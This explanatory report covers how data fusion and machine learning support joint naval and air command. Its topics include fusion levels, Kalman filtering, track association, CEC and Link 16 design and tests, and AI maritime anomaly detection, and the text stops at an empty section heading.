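# Data Fusion and AI-Assisted Command in Joint Air and Naval Forces: Benefits, Failures and Human Oversight

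## What are data fusion and joint command coordination?

Data fusion means combining reports from several sensors or other sources into one estimate of where objects are and what they are. Joint command coordination means directing forces from more than one service, here mainly ships and aircraft, so that they act on that estimate under one plan. People once did both with plotting tables and voice radio. Computers now do most of the combining, and machine learning (software that derives its rules from example data) increasingly helps interpret the result and propose responses.

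Suppose an aircraft carrier is crossing a narrow sea, escorted by a cruiser and two destroyers. Four of its fighters patrol ahead, and a radar aircraft circles high above. Sixty miles out, something is flying low towards the group. The cruiser's radar cannot detect it because it is below the horizon, but the radar aircraft's crew can see it on their screens. One fighter pilot has a faint return in roughly the same direction, and a receiver on a destroyer picks up a radar transmission on that bearing, which may come from the same object. The contact does not answer a coded radio challenge. It could be an enemy bomber, an airliner off its route, or one of the carrier's own jets returning with a broken transponder.

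Someone may have only minutes to work out whether these reports concern one object or three, what the object is, and then what to do. They can lose a ship by hesitating over a real attacker, or kill their own pilots by firing too readily. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg nearly killed their own pilots this way in December 2024, when they shot down a US Navy fighter.

Data fusion is the process of sorting out the reports. *Evolution of the JDL Model*, by Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), who include several builders of the field's standard model, defines it as the use of combined data "to estimate entity states". An entity can be almost anything, from a radar pulse to an enemy fleet. The result is an estimate because a fusion system has to judge which data are relevant, how accurate they are and how far to trust its own method of inference, and it can be wrong about each. Command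 is the process of deciding what to do. Steinberg and colleagues keep the two separate on principle, as estimation and control. They are harder to separate on a warship, because a crew that sees a contact marked as hostile is already well on the way to a decision.

### Who decides what

*Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, defines command and control as the authority and direction that a commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. The report treats battle management, the running of activities under a commander's orders, as one part of command and control. Command and control also includes choosing targets and matching weapons to them.

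In US doctrine, a joint force commander runs the whole operation and usually appoints a commander for each component. The air component commander plans and directs the fight for control of the air across the theatre. The maritime component commander directs the naval forces and sets the priority and timing of attacks within the area of sea that the joint force commander assigns. An area air defence commander runs the whole force's defence against aircraft and missiles. The air component commander normally also serves as area air defence commander and controls the airspace, because the three jobs are so hard to separate. A destroyer captain may therefore answer to an admiral for most purposes while following air-defence rules that an air force general wrote.

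Those rules separate three permissions. Identification authority is permission to label a contact friendly, hostile or something in between. Commit authority lets a commander prepare to engage, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept. Only engagement authority allows anyone to fire, and commit authority does not include it. The area air defence commander normally holds engagement authority for the theatre and can delegate it to regional or sector commanders, but must specify the conditions and limits.

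Navies can also divide command by type of threat. The officer in tactical command of a carrier group can hand air defence to one subordinate, submarine hunting to another and the fight against surface ships to a third. These subordinates keep the senior officer informed but act without waiting for approval, and the senior officer steps in only to stop them. The US Navy calls this command by negation, and allied navies call it command by veto. It suits a dispersed force under fast attack, but because subordinates proceed unless stopped, the usefulness of the veto depends on the accuracy of the senior officer's display. One ship can serve several of these commanders at once, with its missiles assigned to one and its sonar to another, but only one of them may direct its movements.

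Each ship's captain remains responsible for its defence and gets information mostly from the combat information center, a room of consoles and radio circuits. *Division Officer Training*, an undated US Navy text for junior officers, divides the center's work into gathering, processing, displaying, evaluating and disseminating information. It lists sources including radar, sonar, weather forecasts, paper charts and logs. In wartime the key person in the center is the tactical action officer, who represents the captain in the use of weapons. The captain designates qualified officers for this role in writing and usually gives them authority to release weapons, so a watch officer working from symbols on a display may well be the one who fires at an unknown contact.

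### The shared picture and the equipment behind it

Each of those symbols stands for a track, which is a system's running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. Each track has a number that crews on different ships use to refer to the object. This works as long as every unit gives the same object the same number.

A common operating picture is the display of tracks and other information that several units share. The units first need a common frame of reference. In the grid that *Division Officer Training* teaches, all units report contacts relative to one agreed geographic point, so "Red 030 100" means 30 miles west and 100 miles north of that point. If one ship has the point in the wrong place, all of its reports will be off by the same distance and direction.

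An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a transponder can fail and a neutral aircraft may not have the code. Controllers therefore also look at behaviour, such as whether the aircraft is keeping to a route reserved for friendly aircraft.

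Link 16 is a radio data link over which allied ships, aircraft and ground units exchange tracks, their own positions and orders. It also carries voice and each platform's weapons status, according to the trade magazine Armada International. More than 60 countries have adopted the link or are adopting it, according to *Link 16 Interoperability* (2024) by MITRE, the research organisation whose engineers first developed it. MITRE also quotes the late Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski's warning that a unit without Link 16 would be "a blue-on-blue engagement generator", or a cause of friendly fire, on a US battlefield.

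Aegis is the US Navy's shipboard system that joins radar, command displays and weapons control. Its main radar searches for targets, tracks them and guides missiles at the same time, and it can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Its computers merge data from several sensors into a single track file, operators select a weapon, and the system calculates the timing and the point of interception, according to Watermolen's *The shield of the fleet* (2025).

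Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is a US Navy network that shares radar measurements among units to build one composite air picture precise enough to guide weapons. Every unit processes the shared data with identical software, so all units display the same picture. According to the U.S. Navy's *CEC* (2021), a ship can therefore fire at a target that only another unit's radar has found.

That other unit is often a radar aircraft. The E-2D Advanced Hawkeye flies from carriers and has a large radar. From altitude, the radar can detect low-flying objects that a ship's radar would miss. NAVAIR's *E-2D Advanced Hawkeye* lists a crew of two pilots and three mission operators, and the co-pilot can act as a fourth operator. The crew can direct fighters and relay communications between scattered units. Kunstmann notes in *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (2025) that the aircraft carries CEC,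 so its measurements feed directly into the composite picture.

### From network-centric warfare to CJADC2

Lee, Lundy and Krill (2002), in *History of BGAAWC/FACT*, trace the effort to connect these systems to a naval air-defence programme that began in 1977 and later produced CEC. In the 1990s American officers built a theory of war on this engineering. Admiral William Owens wrote in 1996 of a "system of systems" joining sensors, command and precision weapons, and two years later Cebrowski and John Garstka brought the term network-centric warfare to a wide readership. They reasoned that a well-connected force shares more information, which gives its units a common understanding of events and lets them coordinate without waiting for orders, so the force fights better. This holds only if the shared information is right, because errors spread through a network as easily as facts. The Department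 of Defense revived the ambition in 2019 as Joint All-Domain Command and Control, and added "Combined" to the name in 2023 to bring in allies (CJADC2). CJADC2 is a concept for linking sensors, commanders and forces across services and allies, not a single machine. One aim is to end what GAO calls "swivel chair" analysis, in which staff read data from several systems' screens and type it into another. The early slogan promised to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that this idea now looks largely unrealistic and unhelpful, and the narrower version is still far from finished.

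### The levels of data fusion

Engineers needed a way to specify which part of the fusion problem a piece of software solves. In the late 1980s, a subgroup of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), made up of fusion experts and US government representatives, produced the scheme that most of the field still uses. It sorts fusion into levels according to what the system estimates. The table applies these levels to the unknown contact.

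| JDL level | What the system estimates or adjusts | Example in the carrier group |
|---|---|---|
| 0: signal | Patterns in raw sensor data | A destroyer's receiver sorts a jumble of pulses into two separate radars |
| 1: object | The position, motion and identity of one thing | Reports from the E-2D and a fighter become one track, a jet flying at 400 knots towards the carrier |
| 2: situation | Relations among things | The jet is in formation with two others, and a ship nearby seems to be directing them |
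| 3: threat, later "impact" | Probable courses of action and their outcomes | On its present course the formation will be within missile range of the carrier in four minutes |
| 4: process refinement | The performance of the fusion system itself | A check reveals that one destroyer's radar is half a degree out of line, and the system corrects for it |
| 5: user refinement | The fit between the system and the people using it | An operator who knows that a friendly jet has lost its radio questions the label and asks for a closer look |

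The original model had levels 1 to 4, and its developers later reclassified the preliminary processing of signals as level 0. Erik Blasch and colleagues proposed level 5 in the early 2000s, because people interpret what a fusion system produces and steer what it does next. Steinberg and colleagues claim little authority for the model ("We made it up") and have some reservations about the additions. They prefer to restrict level 4 to assessing the system's condition and to count the correction as control. They also see no fundamental reason to confine people to one part of the model, since a person can track a ship by eye and a machine can assess a situation.

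The numbered levels do not have to be followed in order. Knowledge of the situation can establish an object's identity, as when a faint contact is recognized as a fighter waiting for fuel because it is trailing a known tanker. Steinberg and colleagues point out that machine learning can also skip levels and infer a situation directly from sensor measurements. That may be faster, but it could leave an operator without tracks to check the conclusion against.

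### Which kinds of automation count as AI

Public debate about "military AI" tends to treat several technologies as one. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticisms of one type of system often don't apply to another, and they want to drop the term from the debate as far as possible. For ships and aircraft, four things need separate names.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote in advance. A rule might raise an alert whenever a contact fails to answer IFF, exceeds a set speed and descends towards the ship. Decision-support systems are software that offers an assessment or recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. They have existed since the 1970s, and the early ones ran on large hand-built decision trees. When a rule-based system gives bad advice, an investigator can in principle find the rule responsible.

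In machine learning, developers train a model instead of writing most of the rules by hand. They give it many examples, such as radar returns from drones and from birds, and training adjusts its internal settings until it separates them well. The trained model may contain no rule that people can read, and its performance depends heavily on whether conditions at sea resemble the training examples. Language models are machine-learning models trained on text. They can draft a briefing, summarise message traffic or answer a question typed in plain English. Wood and colleagues say only that developers advertise them for such work.

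An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The term describes what people have allowed a machine to do, regardless of how its software was developed. The Phalanx gun, which many warships carry as a last defence against missiles, can find and fire at targets by itself in automatic mode, and could do so decades before the current wave of machine learning. Conversely, a very sophisticated machine-learning model may only colour a symbol on a screen.

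"AI-enhanced coordination" covers machine learning and language models that help people interpret the shared picture or choose a course of action, which is a proposed plan stating which units do what, when and by which route. It excludes autonomous weapons and fusion by fixed rules, although the newer tools get much of their input from such fusion. Real products mix learned models with fixed rules. Wood and colleagues, relying on Palantir's own account, describe its MetaConstellation as combining learned models that detect objects in images, alerts based on rules the user sets, and a language interface for questions. Aegis is becoming a mixture too, as Watermolen reports that machine learning now helps filter noise out of its radar data. If an Aegis ship fires at the wrong aircraft, the fault could lie in a learned filter, in a fixed rule for merging tracks, or with a watch officer who had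 four minutes to decide and was shown a misleading symbol.

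## How does a fusion system combine many sensors into one picture?

A fusion system repeats the same cycle as new reports arrive. It aligns the reports to a common frame, predicts where each known object should be by now, decides which report belongs to which object, corrects each object's estimated position, revises its identity and sends the result to other units. Nearly all of this is fixed arithmetic, and an example with one aircraft and two radars is enough to show how it works.

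A fusion system starts with detections, which are echoes strong enough to cross a threshold. Bath (2002), in *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, stresses that these detections are anonymous, meaning that to a first approximation they all look alike, whatever object reflected the pulse. (Bath is an engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, or APL, which conceived CEC.) There are also far too many of them. Lee and colleagues give figures for a processor that APL built in the 1980s for one of the Navy's main shipboard radars. Each turn of the antenna produced some 20 million opportunities for a detection. An adaptive threshold cut these to about 4,000 hits, checks for interference left 1,200, and merging adjacent hits left 900, from which the tracker drew about 140 track updates. Before the Navy had this processor, operators often turned down the radar's sensitivity to get rid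 of false tracks, which left some threats undetected.

### Registration

Registration means aligning sensors in position, direction and time so that their reports are comparable. Small errors matter a good deal. If a radar's north alignment is off by half a degree, an aircraft 40 km away appears 350 m from its true position. If a clock is two seconds slow, a jet flying at 250 m a second appears 500 m from its true position.

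Errors were much larger in the 1980s. Lee and colleagues write that ships and aircraft knew their own positions only to within a few miles, and that rotating radars were often misaligned with north. Two units tracking the same aircraft would therefore report two aircraft. In the Navy's remedy, called gridlock, every unit aligns itself to one reference unit. This is somewhat circular, because a ship needs to know which tracks it shares with the reference unit to calculate its offset, but needs the offset to recognize the shared tracks. APL's gridlock program solved this in two stages. A coarse search compared the ship's whole pattern of tracks with the reference unit's to find the shift and rotation that best lined them up. A finer calculation refined the answer using the matched pairs, while the coarse search kept running in case the finer calculation drifted. The program made at least 98%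 of the correct matches and fewer than 1% false ones. Every later step relies on the alignment being correct, so a fault here spoils them all.

### Prediction and association

Suppose a ship is tracking an aircraft that is flying straight towards it. Two seconds ago, the ship estimated the distance at 40.5 km, with a standard deviation of 0.24 km (about two-thirds of errors are smaller than one standard deviation). The aircraft is closing at 0.25 km a second, so it should now be 40.0 km away. This prediction is less certain than the earlier estimate because the speed is only approximate and the pilot may have begun to turn. Suppose this added uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.18 km. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent errors add, so the prediction's standard deviation is √(0.24² + 0.18²), or 0.3 km.

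At this moment a radar aircraft reports an object that, after registration, lies 40.6 km from the ship, with a standard deviation of 0.4 km. The system must determine whether the two units are describing the same aircraft. Their reports differ by 0.6 km. If there is only one aircraft and the two errors are independent, the difference should have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5 km. The actual difference is 1.2 times that. Two sound reports of a single aircraft would differ by at least this much almost a quarter of the time, so these plausibly match. A designer who wanted to keep 99% of true matches would accept any difference of up to about 2.6 standard deviations, here 1.3 km.

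A generous limit causes trouble when aircraft fly close together. If a second jet is one kilometre behind the first, with a predicted distance of 41.0 km and the same uncertainty, the new report is 1.2 standard deviations from the first jet and 0.8 from the second. A system that picks the nearest track will choose the second jet, although the odds in its favour are only about three to two. The number of possible pairings also grows very fast as reports and tracks are added. Ten reports can pair with ten tracks in more than 3.6 million ways. Some systems use only the set of pairings with the smallest total mismatch. Others keep several sets and discard the poor ones as more data come in, which takes more computing.

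Bath describes two kinds of mistake that follow from bad association. In a track swap, two tracks exchange their streams of detections. If the crew had already labelled one track friendly and the other hostile, a missile fired at the hostile track will fly towards the friendly aircraft, and the real enemy will be labelled friendly. Stricter matching makes swaps rarer, but it produces dual tracks, where one aircraft appears as two. Dual tracks can lead crews to fire two salvos when one would be enough, and they weaken operators' confidence in the picture. Bath thinks the best way to handle this trade-off is to make the predictions more accurate, so that the designer isn't tempted to set the matching limit too tightly.

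### The update

Once the system has decided that the two reports match, it combines them. For two independent estimates, x₁ and x₂, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the most precise weighted average gives each a weight of one over its variance:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

The ship's estimate gets a weight of 1/0.09, or 11.1, and the radar aircraft's gets 1/0.16, or 6.25. The combined estimate is 40.2 km with a standard deviation of 0.24 km, which is lower than either unit's alone.

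The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, extends this rule to position and velocity together and repeats it for as long as reports arrive. It keeps two things for each track: the state x, a list of positions and velocities, and the covariance P, a table of how uncertain those numbers are and how their errors are related. First it predicts:

x′ = F x

P′ = F P Fᵀ + Q

F moves the state forward in time, by adding velocity multiplied by the time elapsed to the old position. Q is the extra uncertainty from possible manoeuvres. Then a measurement z arrives with error covariance R, and the filter updates:

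K = P′ Hᵀ (H P′ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x = x′ + K (z − H x′)

P = (I − K H) P′

H picks out the part of the state that the sensor measures, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. The innovation, z − H x′, is the difference between what the sensor measured and what the filter predicted. The gain, K, sets how much of that difference the filter accepts. In the example, K = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36, so the filter moves the estimate by 36% of the 0.6 km gap, from 40.0 to 40.2 km. The standard deviation falls back from 0.3 to 0.24 km. This matches the earlier answer because, in one dimension, a Kalman update is the inverse-variance rule with the prediction as one of the two estimates.

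The designer still has to judge what value of Q to use, or what gain to use in simpler filters. A low gain smooths out noise but makes the track lag behind a turning aircraft, while a high gain follows both the turn and the noise. Bath's plot of total uncertainty against gain is bathtub-shaped, with the best setting somewhere along the bottom. That setting depends on how hard the target might turn. The pilot roughly limits how hard a crewed aircraft can turn, because a person cannot tolerate much more than several times the force of gravity, but a missile can turn harder.

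### Why a report must count only once

This arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose the ship sends its estimate of 40.0 km, with a standard deviation of 0.3 km, to a second ship, which sends it back over another radio link as though it were its own track. If the first ship's computer treats this as new evidence, the stated error falls to 0.3/√2, or 0.21 km, but the estimate is no more accurate because both figures come from the same radar.

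This false precision makes the filter give too little weight to the next report. The filter should move its estimate 36% of the way towards the radar aircraft's report, but after one duplicate it moves only 22%. If the same estimate has gone round the network until the filter has counted it ten times, it moves only about 5%, so the one sensor that could correct the estimate has almost no effect.

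Relayed reports are the most obvious cause. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, also lists sensors that rely on the same map or prior estimate, and data streams that share process noise, as when two trackers follow the same unpredictable manoeuvre. It advises units to exchange innovations where possible, because these are closer to independent than finished estimates are. It also advises engineers to check stated errors against actual ones. In one dimension, they divide each gap by its expected standard deviation and square the result, which should average close to 1 over many reports. The example gives 1.44, which is unremarkable for a single report. A persistent average of 3 would mean that the system understates its errors or has an undetected error in timing or alignment.

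A network could in principle record how all of its estimates depend on one another, but *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, a set of lecture notes on the problem, concedes that this is not always possible. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection in 1997 for such cases:

P⁻¹ = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹

P⁻¹ x = ω P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹ x₂

Here ω is a number between 0 and 1 that the system chooses to make the result as precise as possible. Unlike in the ordinary rule, the two weights add up to one, so a duplicate doesn't make the result more precise. If the ship combines its own estimate with a copy, the standard deviation stays at 0.3 for every value of ω.

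Covariance intersection loses precision when the reports really are independent. In the one-dimensional example, the best choice is to give all the weight to the ship, which gives 40.0 km with a standard deviation of 0.3 km and makes no use of the radar aircraft's report. The method does better when the sensors have different strengths. Take two radars that view a target from directions at right angles, each accurate to 0.3 km in range and 1.2 km sideways. Covariance intersection gives a standard deviation of 0.41 km in both directions. That is a much smaller area of uncertainty than either radar has alone, though proper fusion of independent reports would give 0.29 km. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method gives a tighter guaranteed bound for two estimates if nothing is known about their correlation.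 With three or more estimates, a better bound may exist.

### Working out what the object is

Position is a matter of degree, but identity is a choice among categories. The standard way to combine evidence about categories is Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form multiplies odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the aircraft is hostile, divided by its probability if the aircraft is not. As an invented example, suppose the odds that a contact is hostile start at 1 to 4. A receiver then picks up a type of radar that 80% of hostile aircraft in the area would be using and 10% of the others. The ratio is 8, so the odds become 2 to 1. The aircraft is also descending outside any airway, which 60% of hostile aircraft would do and 20% of the others. That ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. The same method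 works for other kinds of evidence, but like position fusion, it gives wrong results if the system counts the same report twice. If the receiver's report arrived by two routes and the system counted both, the odds from that report alone would be 16 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

The starting odds matter just as much. Lee and colleagues write that in peacetime, with commercial flights all around, perhaps one track in 100,000 or more intends to harm the ships. At 1 in 100,000, the same two pieces of evidence raise the chance that the contact is hostile to about 1 in 4,000. Two crews can therefore reason correctly from the same display and reach opposite conclusions if only one of them expects an attack.

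Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets a sensor assign part of its support to a set of possibilities instead of dividing it among them. A receiver might give 0.6 to "hostile" and 0.4 to "hostile, neutral or friendly", where the 0.4 represents ignorance. Support for "hostile" then lies between 0.6 and 1, and support for "friendly" between 0 and 0.4. To combine two sensors, the system multiplies their assignments, credits each product to the possibilities that the two assignments share, discards the contradictory products and rescales the rest. Discarding the contradictions can produce a badly wrong result. If one sensor gives 0.99 to "bomber" and 0.01 to "airliner", while another gives 0.99 to "fighter" and 0.01 to "airliner", the combined support for "airliner" is 1, which means certainty. Lotfi Zadeh raised this objection with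 a medical example.

The naval systems APL describes mostly used simpler methods. APL's automatic identification system, first installed on the carrier USS Forrestal, worked through a ranked list of rules about speed, altitude, airways, national borders and IFF replies. A margin around each threshold kept labels from flickering. If a rule applied above 500 knots, for example, a track might have to reach 520 to gain the label and drop below 480 to lose it. In one test, the system correctly labelled an airliner and all the aircraft playing attackers around it. However, Grant (2002) notes in *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* that crews using CEC's radar and IFF data had to infer the identity of many threat aircraft from suspicious behaviour and from the fact that they were not known friends.

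According to Bath, Boswell and colleagues (2005), in *Detection Systems Information Fusion*, people still made most military identification decisions, using the automated systems as one input. The paper's reason is that people can use information with no fixed format, such as a voice report over the radio, while a program can use it only after someone has turned it into probabilities.

### Sharing tracks or sharing measurements

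Each unit can run this cycle on data from its own sensors. Link 16 and CEC differ in what each unit sends to the others.

Link 16, like the older Link 11, shares finished tracks. The units agree on which of them has the best track of an object, and only that unit reports it. Every other unit can then choose between its own track and the remote one. This reduces the number of reports and avoids double counting, because no unit averages the tracks. It has the same effect as covariance intersection in the one-dimensional example, which kept the better estimate and ignored the other.

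Choosing the better track is difficult. Under Link 11's original rules, a track's quality score depended on how often the radar updated it, not on how accurate it was. The first ship to report an object kept reporting it until its score had fallen by two levels and another ship's score was two levels higher. When the first Aegis cruiser joined the fleet in 1983, these rules often kept its far superior radar from supplying the track. APL's fix let commanders cap the scores of less capable ships.

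CEC shares the measurements themselves, and each unit filters the range, bearing and elevation readings from every radar. This also deals with double counting, provided that each measurement enters the filter only once, because the random errors in separate measurements are close to independent. Bath compares how much each method has to transmit per update:

| Method | What a unit sends | Numbers per update |
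|---|---|---|
| Track selection (Link 11, Link 16) | Position and velocity, with a rough quality score | About 6 |
| Measurement sharing (CEC) | Three measured coordinates and the error in each | 6 |
| Track fusion with simplified errors | Position and velocity, with a reduced table of errors | 15 |
| Track fusion with full errors | Position and velocity, with all covariances and lags | 33 |

Raw data take up no more room than finished tracks because their errors take fewer numbers to describe. The errors in a radar's raw coordinates are unrelated to one another, so three numbers are enough. After filtering, the errors in position and velocity are correlated, so a recipient needs the full covariance matrix to combine the track properly with other data.

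Sharing measurements also works better for manoeuvring targets. When two similar radars pool their measurements, the filter gets data twice as often, and Bath calculates that this cuts the lag behind a turning target by a factor of four. Fusing two finished tracks reduces the random error but not the lag, because each track comes from a filter running at the old rate. The two methods perform about equally for an object that can't manoeuvre, such as a spent piece of a ballistic missile. Viewing a target from well-separated directions also helps, because a radar measures distance far more precisely than angle. The overlap of two radars' uncertainties can then be ten times smaller than either alone.

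Combining measurements from several units into shared tracks depends on good registration and a very reliable radio. If the units cannot remove their alignment errors and the target is easy to detect, it is better to build separate tracks and match them afterwards. Bath estimates that the radio limits the quality of the tracks once more than 0.1 to 1% of messages go missing. Link 11 was far less reliable than that. Its average connectivity was 61% across 20 battle group operations, according to Lee and colleagues, and APL raised it to 97% by transmitting on several frequencies at once.

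### CEC's design and sea tests

CEC therefore needed its own radio network. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an account by APL's staff, describes the first shipboard version. The antenna, with about 1,000 elements, formed a narrow beam that could point at only one other unit at a time, which made the link hard to jam. Each unit had a caesium clock, synchronised with the others to within microseconds, and independently computed the same timetable of transmissions between units. When a link failed, all units revised the timetable in the same way and routed data around the gap. A cabinet of 30 commercial microprocessors fused the data.

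The network supports two kinds of shared engagement. In the simpler kind, remote data direct a ship's radar to the right patch of sky. The radar can then lock on with a single high-power look and at longer range than usual, because it no longer has to guard against false alarms across the whole sky. In the more ambitious kind, called engagement on remote data, a ship fires and guides a missile using only another unit's radar.

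A CEC prototype first went to sea in 1990. The Navy began formal development testing with one destroyer in September 1993. By the following spring, it had fitted CEC to five ships of the carrier Eisenhower's battle group, which had four types of combat system among them. A Customs Service aircraft served as a radio relay. The ships independently built the same composite picture off Virginia, in one of the busiest air corridors in the United States. They also tracked aircraft hidden behind jamming, because the ships viewed them from different directions.

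In June 1994 the group went to a range near Puerto Rico to fire at drones. In most trials the drones dropped to just above the sea, and in some, jamming aircraft screened them from the ships' radars. The first engagement on remote data was deliberately easy. The target was a drone at high altitude, and the testers had barred the firing cruiser, USS Anzio, from contributing its own radar data. When Anzio ordered the engagement, the radar on a second cruiser, USS Cape St. George, automatically began to update the track more often, and Anzio used its data for the shot. Harder trials followed, and the APL account reports that missiles came within lethal distance "in almost all cases", though it doesn't give the number of shots or hits. Later tests in Hawaii extended engagement on remote data beyond the horizon. *Mountain Top* (1997) covers these trials, in which a radar on a mountain stood in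 for one on an aircraft because the early ship equipment weighed about 9,000 pounds and the Navy's carrier-based radar aircraft could take no more than 550.

In the biggest test, a four-hour stress test in February 2001, 11 units maintained 800 to 1,000 tracks over an area of 700 by 800 nautical miles. Grant, who had managed the programme at APL, reports that after further trials that year the Navy's independent testers judged the shipboard system effective and suitable for service. By 2018 more than 140 ships, aircraft and Marine Corps units carried CEC, according to the 2018 reprint of Bath's article.

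Most of this evidence comes from the laboratory that invented the system and ran many of the tests. The Pentagon's own test office, DOT&E, has been less favorable. Its 2004 *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* reported that problems in working with ships' combat systems and data links still prevented operators from getting the full benefit. These were problems with connections to other equipment, not with the fusion method itself. DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* for fiscal year 2024 found too little data to judge the current versions on Aegis ships, Zumwalt-class destroyers or the carrier Gerald R. Ford. In the Zumwalt trial, equipment on a supporting unit failed, so the testers could not assess how well CEC distributed data, one of the trial's main purposes. The 1990s tests show that measurement sharing works, but as of the fiscal year 2024 report it was unclear how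 well the present fleet does it.

### Where learned components enter

The arithmetic described so far uses no machine learning, but developers are now adding learned components at particular steps of the cycle, usually keeping conventional fusion for the other steps.

Machine learning fits most naturally into detection, because a fixed threshold works poorly among waves. *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025) replaces the threshold with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The network compares each part of the radar image with every other part and learns from examples how much weight to give each comparison, so it can assess an echo against the surrounding sea. Its detections then go to a conventional Bernoulli tracker, which estimates the position of each possible target and the probability that it exists. *Integrated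 Detection and Tracking Based on Radar Range-Doppler Feature* (2025) links detection and tracking more closely, using a map of echoes by distance and speed.

Association can also be learned. The 1.2 standard deviations in the worked example measure only distance. *Radar Tracker* (2025) says that matching by position "works remarkably well", but that it struggles when positions are inaccurate or several objects interact. Its network learns to describe each object from the pattern of its radar returns, and uses this description together with position to decide which detections belong together. For the two jets a kilometre apart, where distance alone gives odds of three to two, a difference in their echoes might settle the choice. The most ambitious approach is to learn the filter as well, which is the subject of *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking* (2026). "Causal"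 and "online" mean that the filter uses only data that have already arrived, as any system on a warship must.

Combining sensors can also help classify aircraft. Grant expected future radars to measure an aircraft's main structural parts, and calculated that a network of ships would be much more likely to identify the type if it combined views from several angles. Learned models do well at tasks like recognizing a type from these measurements.

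A learned component must also report how uncertain its output is, because later steps use that uncertainty to decide how much weight to give it. If a detector understates its errors in rough seas, conditions missing from its training data, the filter will give its reports too much weight, as it does when it counts a report twice. A classifier's probabilities also depend on how common each class was in its training data. Suppose half the examples in a training set were hostile aircraft, and the classifier rates a contact as 80% likely to be hostile. That rating implies a likelihood ratio of 4. In peacetime traffic where one aircraft in 100,000 is hostile, the correct probability is about 1 in 25,000, so a display showing "80% hostile" would be badly misleading even though the classifier had worked as designed.

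## What does machine learning add to coordinating ships and aircraft?

A fused picture gives the position and probable identity of each contact, but someone still has to decide which contacts to investigate, which ship or aircraft to send, and how to keep friendly units out of one another's way. Staffs have done much of this by hand. *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare* (Lingel, Hagen and colleagues, 2020), a study of US air operations centres for the research organisation RAND, found a 72-hour planning cycle that relied heavily on meetings and Microsoft Office.

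Researchers traced three imagined missions step by step to find work that AI could take over. In one, US forces evacuate civilians after a nuclear accident like the one at Fukushima. In another, hundreds of small drones watch an area of about 10,000 square kilometres. The candidates included matching units to needs, planning sensor coverage, drafting messages and clearing airspace. Only airspace clearance was useful in all three missions. The researchers also noted that simple automation may be enough in many cases. Learning from data helps most where nobody can write down good rules, such as when identifying which of several thousand ships is behaving oddly.

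### Spotting odd behaviour and ranking contacts

Merchant ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and status over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) puts the traffic at more than 500 million messages a day, far more than people can read. The paper's method learns what normal movement looks like and flags whatever fits badly. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short summary and then rebuilds the input from that summary. Here the input is a run of 50 messages from one ship, with its speed, course and heading and the time, distance and bearing between messages. Training adjusts the network until it rebuilds ordinary tracks accurately. An unusual track comes out distorted, and the size of the distortion is the anomaly score:

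s = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the recorded track and x̂ the rebuilt one. The system raises an alert if s exceeds a threshold.

A track that is normal for a trawler may be abnormal for a tanker. Reported status matters too. Two longline fishing boats may follow almost the same path while one reports that it is fishing and the other that it is only travelling, which suggests that one report is false. A single network trained on all traffic reconstructs both tracks well and misses the discrepancy. In the paper, varying either the threshold for flagging a track or the half of the network that reconstructs it, according to vessel type and reported status, caught more anomalies.

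Such detectors are hard to test because confirmed cases of bad behaviour are rare. *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps* (Oliva, Tomei and Setola, 2026) uses artificial cases, made by distorting the tracks of ships in the Baltic, with some distortions designed around undersea infrastructure. Its classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.837, meaning that it rates a distorted track as more suspicious than a normal one about 84% of the time. However, a real saboteur may not move like an artificial anomaly. *AIS-LLM* (2025), which combines anomaly detection, track prediction and collision warnings in one model, tests for shifted routes, odd headings and odd speeds, but these types don't cover a ship that does harm on a normal route at a normal speed.

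Even a good detector produces too many alerts to investigate. Suppose one flags 80% of ships with bad intentions and 5% of the rest. If one ship in 10,000 has bad intentions, every 10,000 ships will produce about 500 false alerts and at most one real one. The watch team therefore needs the alerts ranked by what each ship could damage as well as by how unusual its behaviour is.

One example is Nordic Warden, a UK-led system that ten northern European countries activated in January 2025 after damage to a Baltic power cable. According to the British government's announcement, *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system*, it uses AI to calculate the risk from each vessel that enters any of 22 areas of interest. If it finds a potential risk, it tracks the vessel and warns the participating countries and NATO. Staff have also registered particular ships from Russia's "shadow fleet",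 the tankers that Russia uses to evade sanctions, so part of the system is a watch list that people wrote. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate and does not explain how the system weighs a ship's history against its present behaviour. That weighting matters because it determines which ship is checked when only one patrol aircraft is free.

### Deciding which unit goes where

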